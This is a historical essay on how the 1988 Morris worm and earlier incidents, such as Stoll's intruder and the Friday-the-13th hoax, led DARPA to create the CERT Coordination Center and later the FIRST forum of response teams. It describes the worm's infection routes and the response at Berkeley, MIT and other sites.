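# The founding of FIRST: from the Morris worm and the CERT Coordination Center to a forum of response teams

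## Computer networks and their security before November 1988

FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, is an association of the teams that governments, universities and companies keep to deal with attacks on their computers. It has no authority over how its members operate. Its history begins on 2 November 1988, when a worm, or self-copying program, written by a graduate student named Robert Morris spread to thousands of computers on the research Internet. Within five weeks DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh to handle such emergencies. Other agencies and networks formed their own teams, and in 1990 ten of these joined with CERT/CC to form the CERT-System, which became FIRST in 1992. In *Trusting Infrastructure*, Slayton and Clarke (2020) treat these events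 as the start of a new kind of maintenance work, the continual repair of a network that was not designed to withstand attack.

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network. A virus, in the narrow sense, needs a person to help it spread, usually unknowingly. Most officials in 1988 called the Morris worm a virus. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explained the difference in a footnote but kept "virus" because the public used it (GAO 1989). An incident is any event that breaks or threatens the security of a computer system, whether a worm or a person causes it. A response team receives reports of incidents and helps to resolve them. Its constituency is the users, networks or systems it serves. A team at the Department of Energy, for example, works for that department's laboratories and has no duty to a bank. Before the Morris worm, no response team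 served the Internet's users.

### The research Internet

The Internet began as ARPANET, which DARPA started in 1969 to test packet switching, a technique that splits a message into small units, sends them separately and reassembles them at the destination. During the 1970s DARPA supported a common set of rules, the Internet protocols, so that separate networks could exchange traffic. By 1983 ARPANET was so busy that the Defense Department moved operational military traffic to a second network, MILNET. Gateways called mail bridges still connected the two networks. A university researcher could reach an Army laboratory through them, and an operator could separate the networks by closing them. Both networks were unclassified, and the systems that held classified information were physically separate from them.

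Other agencies then built on the same protocols. The National Science Foundation funded a backbone in 1986 to link its six supercomputing centers, and by September 1988 about 290 campus networks were connected to it through regional networks. Estimates of the Internet's size counted different things. Two DARPA officials put the Internet community at "300 or more sites", some with thousands of computers on their local networks, in a memo of 8 November 1988 from the file for the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988). GAO counted more than 500 networks and 60,000 computers, and cited an estimate of over half a million users. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *1988 Morris Worm* puts the Internet today at more than 100,000 networks and billions of devices.

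A researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated for GAO that about three-quarters of the machines ran some version of Unix, an operating system owned by AT&T. Berkeley distributed its own version, and several manufacturers, including Sun Microsystems and Digital Equipment Corporation, sold systems based on it. A flaw in a Berkeley program could therefore exist at hundreds of sites at once, and the same repair could, at least in principle, be used at all of them.

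Slayton and Clarke describe the early protocols as designed for free exchange within a small research community whose members trusted one another. Unix had a feature called trusted hosts, which let a user move from one machine to another without typing a password. The finger program let anyone look up information about the users of a distant computer. Stoll (1988) wrote in *Stalking the Wily Hacker* that the scientists at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California put all their research in the public domain, and that many of them felt security measures would only get in the way. The laboratory guessed 20 percent of its own users' passwords by trying a dictionary of likely words.

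Carelessness explains only part of this. DARPA's memo calls ARPANET a "dual use" network, both a laboratory for networking experiments and a service for researchers, and says that the research community had knowingly accepted extra risk in return for functions nobody else yet had. The secure systems of the day relied on physical isolation, cleared personnel and conservative engineering, which made them slower, more expensive and harder to connect to anything else. By 1988 the research community had grown much larger. A network database listed about 200 host computers in 1982 and about 20,000 by early 1987, but the habits that suited the smaller network remained. The number of hosts tripled again in the next two years.

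### Who was responsible for what

Nobody managed the Internet as a whole. The sites that owned the computers had to run and secure them, on the theory that they knew best how much security they needed, and each network had its own operations center. A DARPA official told GAO that this arrangement had given the Internet room to grow. In the fall of 1987 the five federal agencies with research networks did form a coordinating committee, but it was an informal group, concerned mostly with sharing resources and holding down costs. Responsibility for security lay in pieces:

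| Organization | Its part in 1988 |
|---|---|
| DARPA | Sponsored ARPANET and much of the research behind the Internet; regarded research, and not the running of proven technology, as its main job |
| Defense Communications Agency | Funded and managed MILNET; took reports of security problems on both MILNET and ARPANET |
| National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Set criteria for secure operating systems and certified products against them |
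| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce | Wrote security standards and guidelines for the government's unclassified computers |
| Vendors | Developed and distributed repairs for flaws in their software |
| Host sites | Chose passwords and settings, installed the repairs, watched for intruders |

Until Congress passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, Public Law 100-235, the NSA's center led research on both civilian and military computer security. The act moved the civilian part to the National Bureau of Standards, which took the name NIST in 1988. Stoll guessed at the time that Congress wanted to keep military and civilian policy apart. According to GAO, NIST was responsible for standards and guidelines for unclassified federal systems, with technical advice from the NSA, and the NSA kept responsibility for the security of classified information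 in defense and national security.

That division made sense for government computers, but it left out most of the Internet. A university's computer, for example, was neither federal nor classified. Neither agency's role was to take calls about break-ins. Stoll gave both agencies' postal addresses to readers worried about security, and said they set standards, certified secure computers and did research. He told readers to report an actual break-in to the local police, the FBI, the Secret Service, or the investigative branch of whichever armed service was involved. Trouble on ARPANET and MILNET could be reported to the Defense Communications Agency, which would pass the report on to the contractor that ran the network's operations center.

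Responsibility for the networks was unclear even within the Pentagon. When the Department of Defense (1988) briefed reporters about the worm on 11 November, it presented both the director of DARPA and the program manager of the Defense Data Network, the military system that included MILNET. The department's own assessment team then asked for a clearer definition of who handled the security and operation of the Defense Data Network and ARPANET.

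Most vendors sold Unix without its source code, the text that a programmer writes and can change, so a site that learned of a security hole often had to wait for the vendor to fix it. Some vendors sent out a patch, while others held the fix for the next release, which could take six to nine months. Officials of one major vendor told GAO that it held fixes because a single one meant about twelve patches, as the company sold three or four kinds of machine with several versions of Unix on each, and because a hasty patch could open new holes. They also said that the company did not know who all its customers were and that a mailing to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars.

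Berkeley, by contrast, supplied source code and posted its fixes openly on the network, which was quicker but also showed intruders where the holes were. In October 1988 it sent out a fix for FTPD, a program that transfers files. During the next two months, intruders used the hole in FTPD to enter computers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Mitre Corporation. The vendor of the Livermore machines had not yet supplied a patch, while Mitre's staff had patched many of their machines but missed the one the intruders found. System managers at research sites often did the job part-time, alongside their own research, and some sites could not say who their managers were.

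### The intruder at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory

In August 1986, Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had just taken a job managing computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, found that the laboratory's accounts did not balance. *Hunt the hacker*, Sifton's review of Stoll's later book, puts the discrepancy at 75 cents. A user account without a billing address had caused it. Soon afterwards, the National Computer Security Center wrote to complain that somebody at the laboratory had tried to break into one of its machines over MILNET.

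Stoll and his colleagues let the intruder stay so that they could watch him, though they could have locked him out. They attached printers to the incoming lines to record every keystroke, which he could not detect from inside the system, and set up an alarm that paged an operator whenever someone used a stolen account. The printouts showed that he was patient and used known tricks, such as trying obvious account names with obvious passwords. At Berkeley he exploited a bug in a text editor that let him plant a file among the system's own programs, and when the system ran it, he gained a system manager's privileges. From there he used ARPANET and MILNET to search other computers for words like "nuclear" and "norad". Over ten months he attacked about 450 computers and entered more than 30. One of those he entered controlled a medical experiment in real time, and Stoll believed that a patient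 might have been badly hurt if nobody had caught the intrusion.

Tracing him took most of a year. The trail ran from a commercial data network in Oakland to a defense contractor in Virginia, whose modems he was using to dial out, and later to universities in Bremen and Karlsruhe and a telephone line in another German city. His connections were too short for the German technicians to find the line, so the laboratory invented documents about computers for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defense program, and left them for him to find. He spent more than an hour reading them, which gave the technicians time to complete the trace. In 1988 Stoll declined to say whether he had been watching a spy. SPYSCAPE's later *Cyber-Sleuth Cliff Stoll* credits Stoll with exposing Moscow's hackers, and the intruder's circle had sold material to the KGB, the Soviet security service.

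The laboratory had more difficulty finding anyone whose job it was to help than doing the technical work. It first went to the district attorney because it thought the intruder was a local student. When the trail led out of California, the laboratory needed federal help, which was slow to come, and when the trail led abroad, it had to deal with a new set of organizations. Police forces showed little interest until somebody could put a figure on the loss. Stoll wrote that a common answer was "That's an interesting problem, but it's not our bailiwick."

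In the same article, however, he called the cooperation among system managers, technicians and network operators excellent, and he thanked the FBI and its German counterpart at length. He noted that the FBI became much more interested once new criminal laws gave it grounds to prosecute. Most of the organizations he dealt with saw that the break-ins were serious, but he could not find one with clear responsibility for them. Individuals who had seen the printouts had to persuade their own colleagues to act.

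The intruder gained some real access to about 5 percent of the roughly 220 computers that were available when he tried them, but only five sites ever told the laboratory that they had noticed an attempt from its direction. He also read electronic mail and searched it for signs that he had been detected, so the laboratory discussed the case by telephone and told only a few trusted sites. Response teams would later have to deal with sites that reported few attacks and with intruders who might read any warning sent to the whole network.

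Stoll proposed "a central clearinghouse" that would receive reports of security problems, judge how serious they were and send out solutions people could trust. He complained that patches were badly publicized, partly because people who knew of holes were afraid to talk about them and partly because there was no channel for the news. He admitted that he did not know how to inform honest managers without also informing attackers. The article came out in May 1988, and no agency built the clearinghouse before the worm appeared six months later.

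### The virus hoax of May 1988

That same month the network had a false alarm. Around noon in California on Thursday, May 12, a rumor broke that SunOS, the version of Unix on Sun's workstations, contained a "time-bomb" set for the next day, the first Friday the 13th of the year. In January, according to CompuServe Magazine's *Virus History Timeline* (1990), there had been a report of a virus at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem that would wipe out the university's system on the same date.

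With no response team to consult, people asked around. Platt, a programmer in Palo Alto, did so and reported to the network in *ALERT* that the rumor had spread "with extreme rapidity", that one person he spoke to had already talked with at least 30 others across the country, and that nobody knew where it came from. He also noted that it was already Friday the 13th in Australia and Japan, where no one had reported any damage, and concluded that the bomb was probably only a rumor.

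His message did not settle the matter. That Friday, Merritt (1988), in *Unix virus strikes Murray Hill*, posted a "newsflash" that a devastating virus had struck the Sun workstations at Bell Labs in New Jersey, and added that a disgruntled Sun employee was said to have planted it. No such attack had happened. Merritt apologized for being "careless and irresponsible", words that Kennedy (1988), in *Unix virus strikes Murray Hill*, quoted back with a good deal of sarcasm. A system manager reading these messages that day had no way to tell that Platt's careful check was more reliable than Merritt's invention, because both arrived by the same route and neither carried any authority.

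DARPA took the episode more seriously than Kennedy did. Its November memo describes the "tremendous" defensive activity that the rumors set off, and gives the hoax as one reason for having a known place to bring such reports. According to the memo, many of the procedures that DARPA followed when the worm arrived came from its experience of 13 May. The memo does not list them, but the same passage describes the agency passing word between research groups, tracking the situation and advising the people who needed to know. Few outside DARPA had anything similar. The Defense Communications Agency, in an account that GAO cites, found that there had been no plans or procedures for such an emergency and that users did not know whom to tell.

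## How the Morris worm spread and how it was stopped

The Morris worm began spreading on the afternoon of Wednesday, 2 November 1988. An analyst at the National Computer Security Center later went through the mail logs at Cornell University, where Morris was a student, and found two weeks of tests followed by what looked like the launch at 5:01:59 pm Eastern time. By 5:04 the worm had reached a second Cornell machine. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an analysis by two members of the MIT team that took the program apart, adds that other investigators placed the start at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Morris sat at a terminal at Cornell and released the worm on a computer at MIT, which is consistent with both accounts. He became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986,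 and received a fine, probation and community service but no prison term.

### Four ways into a machine

The worm could run only on Digital Equipment's VAX and Sun's Sun 3 computers, and only under Berkeley Unix or a system derived from it. It had four ways to break into a computer.

One way the worm spread was through sendmail, the program that passed email between machines. Its developer had added a debugging feature that let a tester address a message to a command instead of a person. The receiving machine then ran the command, with the text of the message as its input. The worm addressed its message to the command interpreter and put a list of instructions in the text. Several people had told Berkeley during an earlier release that the feature was switched on by default, but Berkeley and Sun kept shipping it that way. Some sites, including Project Athena, MIT's campus computing system,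 had turned it off themselves.

The worm also got in through fingerd, the background program that answered finger queries from other machines. Fingerd reserved a fixed amount of memory for each query and read the query with a library routine that did not check whether it would fit. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the excess overwrote neighboring memory, including the address to which the processor would return when the routine finished. The new address pointed to instructions within the worm's bytes that started a command interpreter, to which the worm could then send commands remotely. The instructions were written for a VAX, so on a Sun the same bytes only made fingerd crash.

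The worm also guessed passwords. Unix kept every user's name and encrypted password in a file that anyone on the machine could read, so the worm could encrypt its guesses and compare the results without making failed logins that somebody might notice. It tried an empty password, the account name, the account name written twice, and the user's own names forwards and backwards. It then tried 432 words that it carried with it, followed by the 24,474 words in the system's spelling dictionary. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) cites earlier work which found that the simplest of these guesses could unlock up to 30 percent of accounts where users were careless. When a guess succeeded, the worm tried the same password on other machines where that user had an account.

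Finally, it used the trusted hosts feature. A worm running under a user's name could start a command without a password on any machine that trusted the one it was on. DARPA's memo in the Department of Defense file describes this as a failure of the outer perimeter, in which the machines on a local network treated anyone already inside as having been checked.

Whichever route it took, the worm then sent over a short program, which the MIT team called the "grappling hook", and the target machine compiled it. The grappling hook connected back to the machine it had come from and fetched VAX and Sun versions of the main program, which the worm tried in turn. Once running, the worm took the name of the ordinary command interpreter, deleted its files from the disk and replaced itself with a fresh process about every three minutes, so that no single process seemed to have been running for long. It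 then searched the machine's files for the names of other machines to attack, starting with the gateways between networks.

### The one-in-seven rule

The worm disabled machines by running too many copies of itself, but it deleted no files and sent no stolen information anywhere. Morris had included a check that should have prevented copies from accumulating. A newly arrived worm tried to contact any copy already on the machine. If one answered, the two exchanged random numbers, and whether the sum was odd or even decided which of them would quit. But one time in seven, the new worm skipped the check. It neither looked for other copies nor answered them, so it ran until somebody killed it or restarted the machine. Spafford called these copies "immortal" and thought Morris probably added the exception in case system managers set up a fake worm to make the real ones quit.

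Spafford's analysis and that of Eichin and Rochlis both give the figure as one in seven. In MIT's first draft, written in the week of the attack, the worm made the check only one time in fifteen, so fourteen copies out of fifteen would survive. In the finished analyses, one in fifteen is the chance that the worm would try to send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley. These attempts always failed because of a programming error.

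If a machine receives *n* copies of the worm, the rule leaves *n*/7 immortal ones on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (6/7)^*n*. That chance is 54 percent after five arrivals, 79 percent after ten and 95 percent after twenty. Seventy arrivals would leave about ten immortal copies.

But every copy was also attacking other machines, and it had no way to detect from outside whether a target already had the worm, unless it had infected that machine itself. Suppose, as a simplification, that each immortal copy gets into each of *k* vulnerable neighbors once. It then produces *k*/7 new immortal copies, so each generation of them is larger than the last if *k* is above seven and smaller if it is below. With 21 neighbors, each generation would be three times the size of the last. University departments with dozens of workstations that trusted one another were well above the threshold.

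Other errors also kept copies running, so one in seven is better read as a minimum for the share that stayed. A worm that lost the exchange of numbers quit only after it had tried the obvious passwords and at least ten words from its own list, and it kept attacking other machines in the meantime. If several copies arrived within a few seconds of one another, only one of them could listen for newcomers, and the rest escaped all later checks. On a slow machine, the exchange could time out, and the new copy then stayed too, which slowed the machine further and caused more checks to fail.

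Spafford suggests another cause, a routine that attacked the local network on every pass through the program. This is probably wrong, because his own footnote and the MIT analysis both describe a bug that stopped the routine from infecting anything.

Russell Brand, a Livermore computer scientist working from home in Berkeley that night, saw the load on his VAX rise a thousandfold within a few seconds. Machines elsewhere ran out of room for new processes and failed completely. MIT's Media Laboratory disconnected from the network because losing its connection was less serious than losing its computers.

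### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

The usual estimate, which LLNL still gives, is that the worm infected 6,000 machines. It comes from an interview on Thursday evening, when two MIT officials told a Boston television crew that the Internet had 60,000 host computers and that perhaps 10 percent of MIT's 2,000 had caught the worm. The 60,000 came from a presentation to network engineers the month before, but the 10 percent was "a pure guess", according to Eichin and Rochlis. Some reporters explained that the 6,000 came from applying MIT's rate to the whole Internet, while others wrote only that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

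The result depends entirely on the guessed infection rate. A rate of 5 percent would give 3,000 machines, and 20 percent would give 12,000. Individual sites also reported very different rates. Livermore found six infected machines among its 825 unclassified computers, less than 1 percent. A message from Stanford said that the worm had reached most of the Unix machines on campus. Stanford had roughly 2,500 of them, so if the message was right, more than 1,200 were infected there alone. DARPA's memo gives a figure of more than a thousand computers by midnight on Wednesday, while Stoll, who had moved to Harvard by then, estimated about a thousand at four in the morning. The figure of 6,000 could be about right, but it did not come from a count, and the evidence supports no estimate more precise than "thousands."

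### From Wednesday evening to Friday evening

Six days after the attack, more than 75 researchers and officials met near Baltimore to compare notes. The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) includes a chronology compiled from their accounts, with a caution that the exact order of events is hard to establish. Stanford and the RAND Corporation noticed the worm after Cornell, at about 9 pm on Wednesday, and Berkeley noticed it at about 10 pm. At 11:45 pm it entered a machine at the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, and by then it had crossed from ARPANET to MILNET.

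The first warning to the network came from Peter Yee of NASA's Ames Research Center in California. It listed the sites under attack and gave a telephone number at Berkeley with the names of two people to ask for. The chronology dates the message to 11:28 pm, while Eichin and Rochlis give 2:28 am. The three-hour gap matches the difference between Pacific and Eastern time, so somebody probably converted the hour wrongly. The later time seems more likely, because MIT's account lists Livermore among the sites in Yee's message and the worm did not attack Livermore until about 1 am.

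Berkeley shut off sendmail and fingerd at midnight, and by 4 am its programmers had a fix for sendmail. Keith Bostic of Berkeley posted it just before 6 am, thirteen hours after the worm's launch. He told managers to rebuild sendmail without the debugging feature, or to overwrite the word "debug" in the finished program if they had no source code. He also advised them to rename the compiler and the linker, the tools that turn source code into a running program. The worm needed both to build itself on a new machine, so renaming them could stop it even if it got in by a route nobody had yet found. At 11:12 am he posted a correction, because the first patch could still let a sender enter debugging mode with an empty command.

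The worm also spread through fingerd, the program that ran the finger service. Livermore installed the sendmail repair on a VAX at 6:30 am and reconnected it to test the repair, but the worm came back. Ed Wang at Berkeley worked out the fingerd attack at about 8 am and sent mail about it to a colleague, who did not read it until the crisis was over. At about 6 pm, the network staff at MIT noticed that the worm was coming from a machine whose sendmail was safe, under a user name that only the finger service used. They suspected finger and telephoned Berkeley, which confirmed it. Bill Sommerfeld, a programmer in the MIT group, then guessed how the overflow worked and proved it by writing a harmless attack that made the target send back the word "Bozo!" Bostic posted a repaired fingerd late on Thursday evening.

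The Department of Energy advised its seven ARPANET hosts to leave the network at 10 am on Thursday, and at 11:30 am the Defense Communications Agency shut the mail bridges between ARPANET and MILNET. According to DARPA's memo, the infection had already spread to MILNET, and the Army laboratory's experience suggests that the closure came about twelve hours too late.

Through Thursday night, programmers at MIT and Berkeley decompiled the worm, reconstructing a readable program from its machine code. Many people feared that it had altered files or left something behind that would go off later, and nobody could rule this out without reading all of the code. MIT finished at 5 am on Friday and Berkeley at 9 am, and they found nothing of the kind. The mail bridges reopened at 11 am, Livermore was back on the network at noon, and by 6 pm, in Stoll's judgment, the worm was "pretty much eliminated".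 But the Army laboratory, which had put a protected machine on the network as bait, caught a live copy at 12:30 am on Saturday.

### What went wrong between the sites

At 3:34 am on Thursday, more than two hours before Bostic's first message, an anonymous warning left Harvard for the same mailing list. Its instructions were to repair fingerd or turn it off, to make sure that sendmail had no debugging feature, and not to run the remote execution service. Andy Sudduth admitted on Saturday that he had written it, and said he had not wanted to explain how he knew. According to LLNL, Morris had turned to a friend at Harvard when he saw that the worm was out of control. The warning described the fingerd hole nearly nineteen hours before Berkeley's repair for it, but hardly anyone saw the warning in time.

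This message took a little over 50 hours to reach MIT, according to the mail headers that Eichin and Rochlis print. It left Harvard at 3:34 am on Thursday, 3 November, and arrived at Project Athena at 5:59 am on Saturday, 5 November. The chronology and many later accounts, including one in Communications of the ACM, give the delay as 26 hours. That figure seems to come from adding up the clock times at each relay and missing a change of date. The MIT team's recollection fits the longer delay, since its members first saw the message when they caught up on their mail on Saturday afternoon. Nearly all of the time was lost at one relay machine, which was offline for most of the crisis.

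It was far from the only one. When managers learned that the worm came by mail, many of them turned off mail or left the network, and in doing so cut themselves off from the repairs. At ten past three that morning, the Media Laboratory told its users that mail would stay off until someone found a cure and a way of "telling everyone how to do it without using email". Turning off mail did not even stop the worm, which could still get in through fingerd or with a stolen password. Eichin and Rochlis later compared the measures that sites had tried:

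| Measure | Effect on the worm | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the network | Very effective | Often inconvenient; cut the site off from repairs |
| Turning off mail | Ineffective | Inconvenient for users and for other sites that relied on the machine to forward mail |
| Removing sendmail's debugging feature | Effective only with other repairs | None for ordinary users |
| Repairing fingerd | Effective only with other repairs | None for users, but required source code |
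| Renaming the compiler and linker | Effective | Somewhat inconvenient for users |
| Making a directory with the name the worm used for its own program | Effective | None, apart from some processor time |
| Replacing weak passwords | Effective only with other repairs | Difficult to carry out, though it affected only users with weak passwords |

Leaving the network made sense for a single site, even though it harmed everyone downstream. Livermore avoided most of the harm. It disconnected at 4:48 am, but its staff stayed in touch with Berkeley by telephone and spent the day advising five other national laboratories, the NSA and several research centers.

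Los Alamos, another Energy Department laboratory, had no such contacts. It learned of the worm from department headquarters at 9 am on Thursday, and according to the National Computer Security Center proceedings, most of the information it received after that was inaccurate. Nontechnical people relayed messages to one another, and the technical staff could not make sense of what arrived. Several patches were circulating, but Los Alamos had no Unix expert on site and could not tell which ones worked or who had written them. This was dangerous because a false patch could have opened a security hole in hundreds of machines at once.

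When the MIT team called Berkeley at 5:45 am on Friday to exchange code, they had trouble convincing the man who answered Bostic's telephone that they were not behind the attack. They gave him a number that he could check against the network's public directory, but he never called back.

The Defense Communications Agency's monitoring center could not have raised the alarm, because its instruments showed no sign of the worm. It received no calls about the worm until early Thursday morning. The network was working as designed, and the worm traveled over it as ordinary mail, finger queries and logins, which looked like routine activity by the hosts. It was also not unusual for one or more machines to go down.

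Reporters took up much of the remaining time. The proceedings describe the time spent on them as "inordinate" at virtually every site, and the Berkeley programmers said that constant calls made it hard to work. MIT did better because its news office gathered the requests into one press conference on Friday, with about ten television crews and 25 reporters. Bostic telephoned during it, and the team had to cut him short. Mike Muuss of the Army laboratory said that his greatest fear had been a tabloid headline reading "Computer Virus Escapes to Humans, 96 Killed."

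### Personal acquaintance and luck

The people who stopped the worm mostly found one another by asking around. On Thursday afternoon the MIT group called Milo Medin, an acquaintance at NASA, who told them how the worm behaved and referred them to Yee and the Berkeley programmers. Mail was stuck on the main mailing list, which was run by SRI International, a research institute in California. The Berkeley programmers found they could speed it up only by telephoning Mark Lottor at SRI and asking him to push the queue through by hand. At 9:20 pm Spafford set up a new list for the people he had been writing to since the morning. Messages on it arrived almost in real time, and Eichin and Rochlis thought it had many of the right people on it.

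The participants called this the old boy network, and the meeting's recommendations credited it, rather than government personnel, with analyzing and eradicating the worm. People who knew Bostic also knew that his patches were likely to be sound, and they could phone him if email failed. An official channel could not have developed these advantages overnight. According to Slayton and Clarke, the coordination of early incident response depended on this kind of trust between individuals.

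Access to the Unix source code and experience with it mattered as well as friendship. Every site that made quick progress in understanding the worm had the code, and most were universities where people worked on it every day. Even with a telephone number to call, Los Alamos would still have needed a Unix expert.

The article in *Communications of the ACM* has a different emphasis, describing the response as led by two DARPA officials, William Scherlis and Stephen Squires. Their own memo for the agency gave DARPA the more modest role of a go-between. That is closer to the chronology, in which the repairs came from Berkeley and the decompiled code from Berkeley and MIT. Scherlis recalled validating fixes and helping to spread them, which was useful when nobody else had that job.

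The network of friends also lost information, as it had with Wang's unread message. Two other programmers worked out the fingerd attack on Thursday evening and wrote to Spafford and Bostic, but in the rush neither man recognized what he had been sent. The same informal habits led to a quarrel with the government a week later. The groups with decompiled code had mostly agreed not to publish it, because anyone could have added a destructive line or two and released the worm again. On 9 November a programmer at Purdue offered a cruder version, a machine-level listing that any infected site could have produced. The National Computer Security Center called several people at Purdue to have it removed. Eventually somebody called the university's president, and the file disappeared. Eichin and Rochlis thought that the center had worried about the wrong thing and had pushed people around. Secrecy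 could not have lasted in any case, since by 8 December Spafford knew of at least eleven decompiled versions.

The worm could have done more damage if it had carried destructive code. It rarely gained a system manager's privileges and did not try to, and DARPA's memo argues that a properly configured system would have protected its users' files even from a destructive version. But many systems were not properly configured, and the worm ran under the names of real users, whose files it could have erased. The Pentagon's assessment team attributed the escape from "a major catastrophe" partly to a few talented people and partly to the nature of this particular worm.

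The flaw that disabled the machines also helped the defenders by making the worm impossible to overlook. A version that ran only one copy per machine could have spread unnoticed for much longer, and DARPA officials noted that Morris could easily have tuned it that way. Morris had also left the original names of many routines in the program, such as "cracksome" for the one that chose how to break in, which helped the people decompiling it work out where to look.

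Berkeley was also lucky that a workshop on Berkeley Unix had brought some of the people who knew the system best to the city that week. They helped decompile the worm. MIT's list of the Berkeley team includes programmers from the University of Utah and the University of Maryland.

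## How DARPA came to create the CERT Coordination Center

DARPA chose Carnegie Mellon to host its coordination center about two weeks after the worm and announced the center on 6 December 1988. Officials documented the center's design well but left little record of the choice of Carnegie Mellon. Jason Healey and Karl Grindal, the editors of a history of cyber conflict, donated papers that the government had released under the Freedom of Information Act, and the National Security Archive (2019), a research archive at George Washington University, put them online. The rest comes from what participants told journalists decades later.

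DARPA's director, Raymond Colladay, told reporters at the Pentagon on Friday, 4 November, that he had started a study of the worm that day. The cover note on the transcript, the Department of Defense's *News Briefing by Dr Raymond S Colladay* (1988), gives that date, and Colladay spoke of DARPA's computers going back on line "today", though the National Security Archive appears to date the briefing to 11 November. He was confident that the network was now immune and thought that DARPA would have caught even a destructive program quickly. Seven and a half hours after the briefing, the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory caught its live copy of the worm. By Tuesday, two of Colladay's officials were writing to him that the speed of the attack called for "more aggressive steps" on security.

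### The meeting of 8 November

The National Computer Security Center called the post-mortem meeting near Baltimore, but it was an awkward host. Its chief scientist was Robert Morris's father, as the news report *Author of Computer 'Virus' Is Son Of N.S.A. Expert on Data Security* had just revealed. The center was also part of the NSA, which Congress had stripped of responsibility for civilian computer security the year before.

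After hearing from the sites, the participants agreed on eleven recommendations:

1. Set up a coordination center, supported jointly by NIST and the NSA, where site managers could report problems and get solutions.
2. Set up an emergency channel that did not depend on the network.
3. Form a response team of people with the right technical skills.
4. Keep up relations with the old boy network.
5. Give the press a single government contact.
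6. Develop standard procedures, including a way to check who had written a patch.
7. Collect reports of infections in one place, on a bulletin board that the National Computer Security Center ran.
8. Involve law enforcement agencies in the planning.
9. Train system operators.
10. Set standards for backups.
11. Develop a common set of tools for analyzing viruses.

The emergency channel was to be a bank of telephone lines connected to digital tape recorders, which would continuously play reports on the state of the network or transmit patches. It would keep working even if an attack brought the network down.

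Some of the other items came from particular failures. Training was on the list because operators had refused to believe it when told that the German intruder had entered their machines in 1986. A routine backup made during the attack would have saved a copy of the worm along with users' files. The participants also worried that a programmer who gave away a repair might be liable if it damaged somebody's system, so they asked for a "good samaritan exclusion" from the law.

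In recommending a response team, the participants recognized that no permanent staff could know every system. An analyst needed detailed knowledge of the particular operating system under attack, which in many cases only the vendor's own programmers had. The participants therefore wanted to arrange in advance for the right specialists to help. Many of those specialists belonged to the old boy network, which was willing to help the government only if the government had its "consensus support and trust". This condition was hard to reconcile with another idea in the same list, that the coordination center might grow into a national command center for government and private networks, because the government could not command volunteers whose consent it needed.

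Lawrence Castro, the National Computer Security Center's head of research, reported that everybody present agreed with the recommendations. The agreement is less impressive given who attended. About half of the roughly 70 people on the attendance list gave the NSA's address at Fort Meade, while only six came from the universities that had done most of the work. The list includes nobody from Sun or Digital Equipment, although the worm ran only on their machines. *Computer Security* (1989), GAO's audit of the episode for Congress, reports that Unix vendors and users met separately on 2 December.

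Castro's list ended with a warning that the Computer Security Act split responsibility for the recommendations between NIST and the NSA. Two agencies in different departments would therefore have to run any single national center together. Castro wrote that his center and NIST were already working on a detailed plan.

### The National Computer Infection Action Team

On the day of the meeting, Scherlis and Squires gave Colladay a more detailed design in *Account of the 2 November 1988 internet virus* (1988). They proposed a National Computer Infection Action Team for the defense and research communities. The team would coordinate emergency responses, check rumors of attacks (such as the May 1988 hoax), and give people a place to discuss prevention.

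The team would have three tiers. An Executive Group of officials at the level of generals and admirals would give the team authority and make quick decisions when needed. An Action Group would support the work within the government. The Associates would be elite system programmers from industry, government and research. Scherlis and Squires called them the heart of the team and wanted appointment to be an honor for a senior programmer. Associates would serve limited terms, with a new group chosen each year so that the team represented the community. Former Associates would remain available for advice.

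The design addressed a problem from the previous week, when the programmers who understood the worm had no official standing and the officials who could close a network knew little about what was happening on it. A small core staff would connect the two groups. It would keep a database of experts and contacts, a network mailbox, a toll-free telephone number and two computers. One computer would be on the Internet for everyday work. The other would connect only to the first, through a protected link, and Associates could dial into it if the Internet failed.

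Scherlis and Squires also warned that sites would not discuss their own infections and weaknesses unless they trusted the team to respect their privacy.

At the end of the same memo, in the copy that the Department of Defense attached to its own review, they added that any formal mechanism must be "at least as efficient as the current process". They meant that it needed clear channels, trust, information flowing in both directions and, above all, the best technical people with the power to act. This was a demanding standard if compared with the response at Berkeley, which had a repair out by the next morning. But Los Alamos would have benefited from even a much slower center, as long as its staff could trust the information they received.

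The designs in the memo and the recommendations have features in common partly because some of the same people worked on them. At the meeting, Scherlis sat on a panel about a "government malicious code information network" with Stoll and officials from the National Computer Security Center, NIST, the Defense Communications Agency and the Pentagon. The Pentagon's member, Lieutenant Colonel Larry Wheeler, then joined the department's review team and prepared its report for mailing.

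### The Pentagon's review

The review team met on 14 November under Diane Fountaine, the Pentagon's director of information systems. Its members included Patrick Gallagher, who directed the National Computer Security Center, and Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director for research. They had the recommendations and the DARPA memo at the meeting. The members approved the summary by telephone on 18 November, and it reached the Secretary of Defense's office on 5 December.

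The team wanted a national center staffed at all hours, though the participants on 8 November would have accepted someone on call with a beeper at night. The center would receive reports, coordinate repairs and confirm where they came from. It would have its own emergency communications, a way to reach senior decision-makers, and contacts among technical experts in industry and universities. It would also be the only point of contact for the press. The National Computer Security Center and NIST would design it mainly for unclassified systems, with technical help from DARPA.

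The Department of Defense summary also said that the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon was starting a prototype for DARPA, and recommended using that prototype as the design model for the national center. A draft press release said the institute's center would directly support the research community on the Internet and serve as a prototype for the broader systems that the NSA's center and NIST would develop. The plan was thus for two centers, with the small one in Pittsburgh serving as a model for the large one.

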